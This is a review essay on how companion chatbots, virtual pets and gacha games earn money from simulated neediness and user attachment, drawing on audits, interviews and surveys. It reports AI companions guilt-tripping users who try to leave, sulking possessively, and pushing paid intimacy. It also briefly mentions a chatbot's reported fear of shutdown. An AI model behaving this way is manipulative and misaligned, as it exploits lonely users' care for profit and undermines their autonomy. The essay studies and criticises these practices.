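# Commercial exploitation of simulated needs and attachment in AI companions

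## Simulated needs, attachment and how the products earn money

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many present a character who seems to need the user, for example by getting lonely, asking for reassurance or not wanting the conversation to end. Virtual pets in the 1990s simulated hunger in a similar way, and some mobile games in which players collect characters also have characters who seem to need the player. The companies that make these products generally earn more when users respond by coming back, staying longer or paying.

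*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used companion apps in November 2025. The researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The reply from one app, Nomi, included the words "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The researchers had followed a short script, so there was little basis for a friendship, and the plea came just as the company stood to lose a paying customer. They do not present this single message as a measure of how often Nomi makes such pleas.

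### Terms

A simulated need is a want, fear or dependence that a product displays to get a response. Examples include hunger shown on a toy's screen and a chatbot's message that it feels lonely. The term leaves open what, if anything, the system feels. A toy's hunger is a number that counts down, while philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether the language models behind chatbots feel anything. A company can earn money from the display whether or not the system has feelings.

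Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, suffers when they are apart, and turns to the other for comfort and security. Psychologists first used the idea to describe infants and the adults who look after them. Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, applies it to chatbots, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* sets out the four markers he looks for:

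- Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay physically or psychologically near the other. Some users of the companion app Replika, for instance, fitted it into their bedtime and lunch-hour routines.
- Separation distress is the pain of losing the other or finding them unavailable.
- A safe haven is someone to go to for comfort under stress.
- A secure base is someone whose support gives a person enough confidence to get on with the rest of life independently.

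The caregiving response is the urge to look after something that appears vulnerable or dependent. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) examines a companion's tendency to make users protective of it, among other traits. The paper's analysis of how relationships with AI companions might go wrong is mostly speculative.

Companion apps often both give care and ask for it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman had asked her companion whether she would die alone, and it reassured her partly by saying that she had her companion. Another told hers every morning that she loved him, and the character kept asking whether she really did. The difference matters commercially because a user who wants comfort opens the app when she is upset, while one who believes a character is waiting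 for her has a reason to open it on good days too.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users' choices or hides information in a way that benefits the seller and harms the user. Rauh and colleagues use a definition that applies regardless of the designer's intent. A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining would qualify, and so would a feature that an app lists as free but limits in the small print. Chen and Hiniker add a narrower term, the relationship-based deceptive pattern, for designs that use people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.

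Not every simulated need is a dark pattern. People who buy a virtual pet want it to get hungry, because feeding it is the game. The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. Rauh's team had two people examine each app independently and could not always agree on it, for example when a character sent a thank-you message after a purchase.

### Virtual pets

In *Purr-ogrammed love*, Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge (2025) reviewed 45 academic texts on virtual pets and arrived at a working definition of a virtual pet as a software creature that often has some autonomy but ultimately relies on its user, and whose condition shows how well the user is looking after it. The best known is the Tamagotchi, which the Japanese toy company Bandai released in November 1996. It is a plastic egg on a keychain, with a few buttons and a small screen on which a creature hatches.

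Air & Space Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* (2021) describes how a Tamagotchi beeps at intervals through the day and the player presses buttons to feed the creature, clean up after it or discipline it. The quality of care determines whether it grows into a well-mannered or a delinquent adult, and it dies if the player ignores it for too long. Japanese versions showed a tombstone when the pet died, while American children learned that it had returned to its home planet. Even a well-kept Tamagotchi lasted only about 12 days on average, and some players took out the batteries to prolong its life.

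Unlike most other games, a Tamagotchi keeps running when nobody is playing. Dodd and colleagues contrast it with *Candy Crush*, which pauses when the player puts it down and resumes on their return, whereas a Tamagotchi dies if nobody plays with it. In *Make it Cuddle, Make it Fight, Market it Pink*, Gunn (2026) distinguishes stand-alone pets from those that live inside larger games. Stand-alone pets like the Tamagotchi need small amounts of attention all day, and the reward is a happy, growing creature. Pets in larger games, such as Pokémon, need bursts of effort, and the player looks after them partly so that they will fight better. The stand-alone pet is the closer ancestor of the AI companion because the relationship is the main activity in both.

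A Tamagotchi cost $15 to $17 in the United States, and after the sale its simulated needs earned Bandai nothing more unless the family bought another. Bandai sold 5 million in Japan in under six months, but the craze passed and left it with a huge unsold stock. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Japan's "Tamagotchi" Digital Pet Toy Marks 30th Anniversary* that this led to a special loss of 6 billion yen in the year to March 1999. Bandai stopped selling the toy, brought it back in 2004 and had passed 100 million sales by the summer of 2025.

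The companies behind later virtual pets found ways to earn money while users cared for them. On Neopets, a website that opened in 1999, children got food for their pets by completing tasks and playing mini-games, and traded goods with one another at prices they set. Brands such as Disney and McDonald's appeared inside the pets' world, so the time children spent there had value to advertisers.

Free-to-play games, which cost nothing to download, sell relief from the conditions they impose. A pet game on this model can charge for food, medicine, reviving a dead pet or skipping a wait. Timers are also common in other kinds of games. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found that a quarter of the games in its sample held players back with delays, a design that goes together with selling boosters to speed up progress.

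Aavegotchi, a pet game that runs on cryptocurrency, charges players for some ways of showing affection. Each of its pixelated ghosts has a "kinship" score. According to *Towards Understanding Player Behavior in Blockchain Games* (2022), players raise the score by petting the ghost every twelve hours and by feeding it potions, which they buy with the game's own tokens. They also have to lock up other tokens as collateral to claim a ghost. Because players can also win tokens, it is hard to know how much of this care comes from fondness and how much from the hope of profit.

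### Gacha games

Gacha is a game mechanism in which players pay for a random draw of characters or items. The name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense toys in capsules without letting the buyer choose which one. Players usually buy in-app currency, virtual money that can be bought or earned in an app and spent there, and then exchange it for draws. *Playing to Pay* found at least one gacha mechanism in 92.5% of the Korean games it examined.

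Chance makes the cost of a particular character hard to predict. If a game gives out the card a player wants in 1% of draws, getting it takes 100 draws on average, but about 37% of players will still not have it after 100 draws (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Many games limit this bad luck by guaranteeing a rare card after a set number of draws. Players may keep spending even after they get the card they wanted. In *Honkai: Star Rail*, players who obtain a strong character must then gather materials to improve it, and developers can keep a collection from ever being complete by adding new items.

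Games can sell a rare sword through random draws, but the games that matter most for attachment put a loved character in the draw instead. *Love and Deepspace* (2024) is an otome game, a romance game for women in which fictional men court the player. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) reports that the game attracted more than 50 million players in its first year. Its draws yield "memory" cards that contain romantic scenes with the characters, so a player who wants more of the relationship has to rely on chance to get it.

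The men in such a game may profess love or longing, but they do not starve if the player stays away. Their lines are mostly fixed because writers prepare the story in advance. In *The Real Her* (2025), an interview study about love between humans and AI, young adults compared otome games with chatbots. They found that AI could adapt to their feelings in open-ended conversation, while the games followed set storylines. Some thought that better AI might eventually replace the games for them.

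### Companion apps

A companion app mainly offers an ongoing simulated friendship or romance with an AI character. Users typically choose or create the character, including its looks, personality and backstory. When a user writes a message, the app sends it to a language model along with a description of the character, the recent conversation and often some stored facts about the user. The model writes a reply in the character's voice. Nobody has to script the character's lines beforehand, so its appeals to the user can mention their exam, boyfriend or bad week.

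The needs these apps display come either from the model's replies, like Nomi's plea, or from the surrounding app, which the developers design directly. Replika shows its character as an animated figure living in a room, and a "diary" describes what the character did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues found human-like features of both kinds and sometimes could not tell which kind they were looking at. A company that wants to remove an appeal can delete a diary entry, but it has to train or instruct a model to stop writing pleas.

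Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. According to *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), Replika, Nomi and Character.AI (where users talk to characters that other users have made) have each reported millions of users.

Subscriptions are one of these apps' main products, and they unlock features such as extra characters or image generation. All five apps the Dublin team tested also had an in-app currency, which users could spend on items for the character or on more and better AI-generated content. Such currencies obscure how much real money a purchase costs. They also tend to leave a balance too small to buy anything, which gives the user a reason to top it up or come back.

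Some of what the apps sell is closely tied to the relationship itself. Paradot told its tester that it was creating memories of their conversations, then showed an upgrade offer when the tester tried to view them. Linky had its own gacha games, with cards of varying rarity. Linky, Paradot and Replika assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". HiWaifu earned money from users who bought nothing by playing a full-screen video advertisement every time they opened a chat. Under that model, a character earns more if users feel they should check on it, because each return shows them another advertisement.

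### General-purpose chatbots as companions

People also find companionship in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots that companies sell mainly for work and information. Estimates of how many do so depend heavily on the survey question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey that Elon University ran that May, classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. But the category included anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, and the most common by far was amusement.

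Narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon's survey gives a figure close to Pew's 4%, since one in five of its companion users, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when feeling lonely. The 5% figure is probably a better guide than 27% to how many people use AI as company.

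Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support, compared with 1% and 2% of those 65 and over. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 33% had used AI companions for social purposes, ranging from conversation practice to romance. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

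A chatbot can display a need without having a diary or a relationship level. Six of the sixteen people in Chen and Hiniker's study had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot. One of them, a 24-year-old man, told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. Its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved, and he immediately asked what had made it worry.

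## Why an apparent need can be turned into revenue

The student had told his companion that he was tired, and after one reply from it, he was caring for it instead. This kind of reversal can earn a company money if caring for something makes people attached to it and attached people are more valuable customers. Researchers argued for both claims before chatbots could write a convincing plea.

### How caring leads to attachment

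Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began observing people with Tamagotchis and other responsive toys in 1997. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) called nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers. She argued that people come to love what they look after, so a child who starts to act as a toy's parent comes to love the toy.

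In one of her studies, 30 elementary school children took home Furbies, furry robots that at first speak only an invented language and pick up English over time. Most of the children were convinced they had taught their Furby English. When the robots began to break, most refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". A new Furby was just as good a product, but the child had not raised it. This attachment gives the maker some protection from competitors, because a rival can copy the product but not the customer's history of caring for it.

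Turkle's evidence comes from field observation, much of it with children, so it cannot separate the effect of a toy's apparent needs from that of its voice, movement or novelty. Judith Donath, in *Artificial Pets*, an entry for a 2004 encyclopedia of animal behavior, attributed the attachment to four features of the pets' behavior. The pets appear to have goals of their own and make demands. They depend on their owners, who feel responsible for them. They need frequent attention, and the time owners spend on them gives the owners a stake in their well-being. They also develop according to how they are treated, so owners can take pride in them.

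Donath noticed that leaving a dinner because a virtual pet needs attention seems reasonable to people who think of it as a pet, but obsessive to those who think of it as a game. Virtual pets on computer screens never became nearly as popular as the ones on key chains, partly, she thought, because owners could turn them off, so their needs lacked urgency. Users can also close a companion app, but Replika's diary suggests that the character's life continues while the app is closed.

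In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a companion that comforts users while appearing lonely or hurt engages their caregiving response as well as their attachment. He calls it "caregiving-system capture" when an app uses that response to keep people from leaving. Users who leave then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them.

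He says other objects of attachment largely lack this pull on the caregiving system, although his own comparison table lists it for pets and humans too. A clearer difference is that a company can influence when a character seems lonely and what the user can do about it, while a dog gets hungry whether or not anyone profits from it.

De Freitas derives two testable predictions. People should stay longer in response to pleas if experimenters have first made them more attached, for instance through repeated conversations. Guilt and a sense of responsibility should help explain why some people replace human company with AI, even after researchers account for the comfort it gives them. He suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable, as may older people who have lost family or pets and have fewer others to care for.

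### Early warnings about robots

Robotics researchers saw early on that someone could use these bonds to sell things. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (in a 2011 MIT Press collection), Matthias Scheutz imagined a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection for it to sell them products. A human friend might hold back out of guilt or empathy, but the robot most likely has neither. Scheutz suggested building robots with emotional mechanisms that could give them feelings about themselves and others, though this might not restrain a manufacturer, which could adjust those feelings too. He later co-wrote a more balanced review, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which looked for ways to keep the benefits of attachment while reducing risks such as deception.

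In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2015) argued that the US Federal Trade Commission should take the lead on consumer robots, since it already polices practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. But a robot can look sad without misleading anyone. Hartzog also pointed to a rule against "abusive" conduct in the sale of financial products, which covers taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests, or of their reasonable reliance on a company to act in those interests. He thought a regulator with this power might be better placed to deal with companies that exploit people's tendency to bond with robots.

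Designers already knew that apparent weakness was useful. Hartzog quotes the creator of BlabDroid, a small cardboard robot that films people as they answer its questions. The creator said people open up more when the robot seems as vulnerable as they are.

*On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, a Literary Hub excerpt from robot ethicist Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* (2021), retells Hartzog's scene in which a family's beloved robot vacuum cleaner looks up with big, sad eyes and asks for a software upgrade. Darling also gives a real example, Sony's robot dog AIBO, which then cost $2,899.99. It needed a connection to Sony's servers, which was free for three years, and Sony had not announced the price after that. Owners had held funerals for earlier AIBOs that nobody could repair. Darling asked whether Sony would base the price of the connection on the cost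 of the servers or on how much a household would pay to keep its dog alive.

Donath (2018), in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, called the original AIBO robot dog "innocent" because its designers wanted people only to like it and play with it. She contrasted it with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which also helps people buy things from Amazon. She expected later robots to become an advertising medium. People want to please someone they are fond of, so a robot's tastes and suggestions could influence them more than an ordinary advertisement does.

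### The seller's arithmetic

Companion apps commonly charge by the month, so the revenue from a subscriber depends on how long they stay. Businesses track this through churn, the share of paying users who leave in a given period, and lifetime value, the total revenue they expect from one user.

The numbers in this example are invented. An app charges $15 a month, and 10% of its subscribers leave each month. A new subscriber pays for the first month, has a 90% chance of paying for a second, an 81% chance of paying for a third, and so on. The expected number of payments is the sum of these chances:

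1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / 0.10 = 10

Lifetime value is therefore 10 × $15 = $150. If churn falls to 8%, the expected number of payments rises to 1 / 0.08 = 12.5, and lifetime value rises to $187.50.

Churn would fall by that much if a plea persuaded two out of every ten subscribers who were about to cancel to stay. The company would then earn 25% more per subscriber, even if the other eight left annoyed and the two stayed only out of guilt. It would still earn more overall if bad publicity about the pleas drove away fewer than a fifth of new customers, because 80 subscribers at $187.50 bring in as much as 100 at $150.

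The example leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes that long-standing subscribers are as likely to leave as new ones. Better conversations could also reduce churn by the same amount and bring in the same revenue. A team that judges changes to an app only by their effect on retention could therefore end up adding pleas even if nobody set out to manipulate users.

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research on manipulative farewells, which are emotionally loaded replies to a goodbye that try to keep the user from leaving. The research found that these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. However, a user who sends a few more messages will not necessarily pay for another month.

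The extra time users spend in an app is worth more to a company that sells advertising or items there. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earned about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. At those rates, an extra hour of use a day would bring in $0.90 over 30 days without the advertising and $4.50 with it.

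Selling extras also gives a company a reason to deepen the attachment. Muldoon and Parke call the result an "emotional upselling loop". In one case they describe, users received unrequested voice messages that they had to pay to hear. The accompanying text read "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time".

### A map of possible causes and harms

A company's incentive to make its AI companion display needs does not establish that it does so deliberately, or that users suffer as a result. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox et al., 2025) describes the possible causes and effects of harmful traits, two of which involve simulated needs.

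High attachment anxiety means excessive neediness, distress when the user is away and hostility toward the user's other relationships. One Replika user, for example, reported that their companion had repeatedly said it would prefer that the user date nobody else. A system has a propensity to engender protectiveness when its displays of fear, suffering or need tend to make people want to protect it. The paper's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who sought a lawyer for the company's LaMDA chatbot after it reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. Google dismissed him for disclosing confidential information while campaigning on the chatbot's behalf.

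| | High attachment anxiety | Propensity to engender protectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | Commercial incentives; training or design that aims at engagement; training data full of jealous lovers; constant availability; rushed development; efforts to make characters believable; giving users what they want at the moment; a lack of norms for such relationships | Commercial incentives; training or design that aims at engagement; efforts to make characters believable; a lack of norms for such relationships |
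| Possible harms | Less autonomy; stress from constant reassurance; isolation and poorer human relationships; in an extreme case, death | Grief and guilt; less autonomy; deception; conflict over how to treat AI; care and resources diverted from people and animals; reluctance to shut down a dangerous system |
| Comparison design | A companion that encourages the user's other relationships | A companion that is open about being a computer system and avoids displays of suffering |

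Knox and colleagues call these links hypotheses and propose testing them with randomized trials and other studies. They do cite some evidence, including the audit behind the Harvard findings on farewells.

Commercial incentives are only one possible cause of a companion's neediness. A model could pick up possessive behavior from romantic fiction without anyone at the company wanting it, and some users choose insecure or controlling characters because they enjoy them. A needy companion is therefore weak evidence of a company's intentions. The paper connects users' spending most directly to a different trait, the lack of a natural end to the relationship, because people may keep subscribing out of a sense of commitment to the character.

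The paper judges whether a companion harms someone by comparing that person's situation with two alternatives: having no companion, and having a more responsibly designed one. The companion has harmed them if they are worse off overall than they would be in at least one of them. Suppose a lonely woman feels better for talking to a companion every evening but has stopped seeing a friend because the character sulks when she goes out. She may be better off than she would be with no companion, but she is worse off than she would be with one that wished her a pleasant evening, so the sulking companion counts as harmful.

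This standard is demanding because a critic can nearly always imagine a better version of a product. It is more useful for judging a particular feature, such as the sulking, than companion apps in general. The paper also allows an exception for products such as AI pets whose benefits depend on evoking care, provided those benefits demonstrably outweigh the harms.

### When selling becomes exploitation

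A product can harm its buyer without exploiting them, as a badly made mattress does. To call the sale of simulated needs exploitation is to accuse the seller of profiting by turning something about the buyer against them. The concerns of these writers can be combined into an argument:

1. People feel an urge to help something that appears to need them, even when they know that it is artificial.
2. A company can shape when and how its product appears to need the user.
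3. The company earns more when users respond.
4. Some users who respond end up worse off than they would be with a similar product that made no such appeals, and on reflection they would rather not have responded.
5. A company exploits people when it knowingly profits from their urges in a way that leaves them worse off and that they would reject on reflection.
6. A company that knowingly makes money from such appeals therefore exploits those users.

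The psychology and the business model support the first steps of the argument well. The harder questions are how many users end up worse off and whether the definition of exploitation is right.

Muldoon and Parke locate the wrong in the business itself. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts the theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to a hope that gets in the way of a person's flourishing. They argue that a companion draws users into growing emotional investment, leaves the company in sole control of the relationship, and can displace the human relationships that would help more. The company sells relief from loneliness but can profit when the loneliness continues. Muldoon and Parke accept that the company's interests partly overlap with the user's and that these dynamics do not affect everyone.

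However, an incentive to prolong a problem does not by itself make a business exploitative. Dentists earn more from patients with bad teeth, but most still try to fix the teeth. The charge would be stronger if companions displaced human relationships, but De Freitas considers this unsettled. In his view, the best studies are a four-week randomized trial and a year-long survey that followed the same people, and neither had a comparison group that went without AI.

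Charging more because people care is not enough to make a business exploitative. Darling points out that caterers and photographers charge more for weddings than for other events, and that Americans were spending $29 billion a year on veterinary care. Some of this may take advantage of people's emotions, but a vet who charges for treating a sick dog did not make the dog ill, whereas a companion app can create the distress it charges to relieve.

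### Fiction, dolls and comfort

Turkle's research suggests that knowing a companion is fictional gives users limited protection, which weakens one defense of these products. In 2001 she and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that had a broken arm at the time. The children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. The robot's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a computer screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

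These were children with an impressive physical robot, and nobody was asking them for money, but older users describe something similar. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, found that users sometimes felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial. One of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed suspected that the platform was nudging him to chat, yet he still thought his companion might need company more than he did. Muldoon and Parke explain such reactions with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. If users know the companion is artificial, the charge of deception is weaker, but the company can still be accused of taking advantage of their response.

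People also pay freely for novels and dolls, and few would call that exploitation. Turkle responds that a child has to imagine a doll's wishes, whereas a robot can cry "Hug me!" Donath similarly distinguishes objects that people imagine to be alive from objects designed to seem alive. These distinctions explain why the pull is stronger, but a strong pull is not wrong in itself, and good novelists also make readers care about characters. More importantly, a companion can appeal to a user just as they try to leave and base that appeal on what they have confided, whereas a novel cannot react when its reader puts it down. A virtual pet falls in between because its hunger follows general rules, but its maker may charge for the food.

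AI companions provide real comfort. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief came largely from feeling heard. It recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more, although those pairs had first met briefly in person. In a further study, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from killing themselves.

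A companion can make someone feel heard without pleading with them to stay, so De Freitas thinks designers could remove the pleas and keep most of what helps. That may not be true for everyone, because some people enjoy being needed. Muldoon and Parke write that caring for others can give life purpose, although they think AI companions cannot offer this because the companions have no needs. Donath sets out a more favorable view, in which compassion is a practice that grows stronger with use, whoever receives it. For someone with nobody to look after, a character's apparent dependence could be part of the benefit.

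Whether an appeal serves the user depends partly on whether it satisfies what they want on reflection or only what they want now. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. Giving them the cigarette satisfies only the immediate desire. Similarly, a user may want to reassure an upset character at midnight but also want to make a habit of going to bed on time. The urge to nurture can also serve the longer-term wish. Darling describes an early Fitbit activity tracker that displayed a flower that grew as its owner walked more, which helped people do something they had bought the device to do.

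This distinction is less useful when someone has thought about the relationship and still wants it at almost any price. Darling expects that some people will be willing to go bankrupt over a social robot even though they know exactly what is happening. If exploitation requires that users object on reflection, a company that takes these people's savings has not exploited them. On Muldoon and Parke's account, the company would still be at fault, because the wrong lies in running a business that profits from dependence, even if the user has come to accept it.

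## Inspections of virtual pets, games and companion apps

The charge of exploitation depends on whether companies make characters appear needy at moments when this is profitable. Researchers can check part of this by using the products as a customer would and recording what happens. Some of the clearest examples come from apps for small children, in which characters asked for attention and money before chatbots could hold much of a conversation.

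### Children's apps

*Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) examined 135 apps that young children used or that Google's app store listed for ages five and under. Almost half featured characters from toy or cartoon brands, and 30% sold items inside the app. In some apps, a character looked disappointed when the player passed over an item that cost money. One of the researchers recalled in PBS's *Advertising in Kids Apps* that one character started crying if the user did not click on a purchase.

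In *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop*, the player baked desserts for Strawberry Shortcake's friends, and she always recommended the tools that cost money over the free ones. The researchers bought some of these tools and found that the metal knife cut a cake in one swipe, while the free wooden knife took many strokes. After a few levels, players could not fill the friends' orders without buying something. *Masha and the Bear Vet Clinic* made money by offering faster or more effective treatments for sick animals to players who watched a video advertisement.

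Meyer and colleagues described using familiar characters to sell things as a misuse of parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with characters and celebrities. Children trust characters they know and pay more attention to them. The researchers did not count how many apps had characters who reacted to purchases, so their examples don't show how common the practice was.

For *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) used records from the devices of 160 children aged three to five to find the apps on which each child spent the most time. Trained adults then played each of the 133 apps for 10 to 15 minutes and checked it for 11 manipulative features. Two of the features involved a character who used shame, taunts or manipulation to keep the child playing or to sell something.

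Characters pressed the child to keep playing in 33 apps (25%). The cat in the virtual pet game *My Talking Tom 2* asked "Do you want to give up?" when the player chose not to continue to the next level. *Blockcraft 3D* sent a notification that people were protesting the player's absence. A character or narrator pushed purchases in 25 apps (19%). The title character of *Kick the Buddy* told players on the store page, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" *Todo Math* showed a character with a large tear in its eye while inviting the child to sign up for a free trial of the paid version.

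Only 19% of the apps the researchers examined used characters to pressure children to make purchases, but about 66% of the children had at least one of these apps. A few very popular apps probably account for the gap. One may be YouTube Kids, where people and characters in videos promoted their own branded products. For many of these children, the pressure may therefore have come from a video host advertising toys rather than a pet begging for food.

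The researchers looked only at the apps each child used longest, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how common manipulative design is in children's apps generally. Twenty-six apps had none of the 11 features, and those from the nonprofit PBS KIDS had none except autoplay. Free apps had a median of three features and paid apps a median of one, which is consistent with developers using such features to make up for not charging upfront.

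Both studies support Chen and Hiniker's point that designs exploited people's urge to maintain relationships long before AI companions existed, although the characters in these apps spoke only scripted lines.

### Character-collecting games

The Korean study *Playing to Pay* found gacha in most of the mobile games it examined, but counting payment mechanics does not explain why players want a particular character. Blom's *Attachment, Possession or Personalization* looked at this question in *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a 2020 Nintendo game in which animal villagers come to live on the player's island. An island has room for ten of the game's more than 460 villagers, and chance largely decides which ones turn up.

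Villagers do not depend on the player for survival as a Tamagotchi does, but players still worked hard to get the ones they liked. Within weeks of the release, they were trading villagers on Nookazon, a fan-run website. In 2021, Blom found the most sought-after villager, a cat named Raymond, selling for an average of 5 million bells, the game's currency, while an unpopular villager, Pancetti, sold for about 474,000. Some players cheated one another, for example by switching off the console after the buyer had paid but before the villager had agreed to move.

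Nintendo also sold cards that let players bring a particular villager to their island, but buyers could not see which cards were in a pack. A pack cost €5 to €12 and held six cards from a series of 100. If every card were equally common and no pack contained duplicates, each pack would have a 6% chance of containing a given villager, and a buyer would need about 17 packs on average, costing roughly €80 to €200. On eBay, Blom found the card of Marshal, another favorite, listed for €3 to €100, while Pancetti's generally cost €3 to €10, suggesting that some fans would pay a lot to avoid relying on chance.

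Blom argues that understanding players' attachment to the villagers requires looking at how Nintendo made them scarce. She doubts that affection alone explains the trade, since people who swindle others over a villager are not necessarily fond of it. Random draws can still make money from a character that players love, even if the character needs nothing from them. Blom cites research by Lax and Mackenzie suggesting that affection also matters in gacha games, where players can take getting a character as a sign that it returns their feelings.

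### Five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues carried out a detailed inspection of apps that combine payment mechanics like these with characters who converse. Starting from a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the largest user bases among those that focused on simulated relationships and let users customize the characters. One researcher used each app on a factory-reset phone, following a script and recording the screen, in three stages:

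1. The researcher opened the app, created an account and made a character.
2. The researcher explored the app without paying. This included sending a few messages, trying the memory, voice and image features, and clicking through the settings, shops and games.
3. The researcher bought a small amount of in-app currency, took out a subscription, tried the features it unlocked and followed the steps to cancel.

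The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, logged any notifications, and then sent the character another message. For the second and third stages, the two annotators assigned to each app worked from the recordings and then compared their notes.

They sorted most dark patterns into two types and put the rest in a third category. Information-flow patterns mislead users, or hide or delay facts they need, such as what a subscription includes. Choice-architecture patterns steer users by the way an app presents or restricts their options. They separately recorded anthropomorphism, or design that makes a character seem human, including by giving it internal states such as emotions, desires or hunger.

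| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphism | Of which internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 8 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 9 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | 14 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | 23 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 | 61 |

The figures are counts of the dark patterns that annotators noticed in a single walk-through, so an app with more screens could have a higher count because there was more to inspect. Many of the patterns are also common in subscription businesses. For example, just over half of the choice-architecture patterns presented one option more prominently than another.

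The 61 annotations for internal states come closest to a count of simulated needs, but the category also includes apparent states in which a character needs nothing from the user, such as when it says it is happy or is thinking about a walk. Of the 171 annotations of human-like design, 84 concerned model-generated content, 67 concerned the surrounding interface, and 20 were unclear.

The features the team described show more clearly how the apps connect the relationship to revenue. Characters in all five apps expressed openness, vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation. They claimed a bond with new users, which gave them a pretext for sounding hurt if a user later wanted to leave.

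All five apps also encouraged regular visits. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the offer daily. Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for turning on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, mostly with suggestive content, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. The characters also prompted users to return by expressing worry after an absence. Unlike the daily rewards, which appeal to self-interest, this worry gives users the sense that staying away affects someone else.

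Replika placed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Buying the companion a jacket can therefore feel like giving a friend a present. Annotators disagreed about a similar case, the thank-you message after a purchase. People thank each other for gifts, so users might find silence odd. But a thank-you also rewards spending, and the company can make sure that one follows every purchase.

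Paradot awarded "relationship points" that counted toward the user's level with a character. Linky charged in-app currency for its gacha draws, and its game center had slot machines. The annotators disagreed about whether the lack of a warning about the gacha games was itself a dark pattern.

When the researchers said they would unsubscribe, only Nomi's character begged them to stay. Linky's character asked "Why would you do that?" and Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's character gave a mildly guilt-inducing reply but then walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression.

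Nomi was also the only one of the five apps that the team did not criticize for unclear information about how to unsubscribe. An app can plead with users while making the practical steps clear, or the reverse. Regulators who check only the cancellation screen would miss the pleading.

To compare their findings with users' experience, Rauh and colleagues searched almost 14,000 reviews of the five apps from April 2025 to April 2026. Among the reviews most similar to a description of human-like design, more of the relevant ones had positive ratings than negative. One reviewer praised Nomi because it "feels like a real person in real time". Customers like the product partly for the same realism that makes a plea persuasive.

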